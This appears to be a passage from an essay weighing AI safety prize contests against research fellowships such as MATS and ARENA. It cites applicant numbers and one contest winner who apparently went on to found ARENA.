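Contests work better for finding fellowship candidates than for replacing fellowships, because a beginner who wins usually still needs a mentor, an income and several months to learn. Wentworth judged the Distillation Contest's winner to be about ready for MATS, so that $9,000 contest may have found a suitable candidate for a fellowship that costs several times as much.

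The fellowships already have plenty of candidates. In summer 2026, MATS had about 2,000 more applicants than places and ARENA more than 500. Another good applicant from a contest would probably displace someone almost as good. A funder who wanted more researchers might do better to pay for more places. A contest is also a slower way to apply, since MATS says its application takes one to two hours, while an ELK entry may have taken 20 or 30.

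A contest is more useful if it reaches people who would never have applied for a fellowship. A student who finds a flyer in a computer science building is more likely to be one of them than a researcher who already reads LessWrong, and costs less to reach. That favors small student contests and weekend hackathons over large prizes, provided someone follows up with the people who do well.

A Cambridge student named Callum McDougall won $500 in the Distillation Contest in 2022. He is very probably the same Callum McDougall who founded the training program ARENA, now works at Google DeepMind, and spoke to ARENA's 2026 participants during their week on interpretability. If so, at least one of the contest's eight top winners probably holds a safety position four years later, and the course he founded has trained many others. He may well have done all this without the contest, but it cost $9,000,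 so even a small chance that it helped him would make it worth the money.
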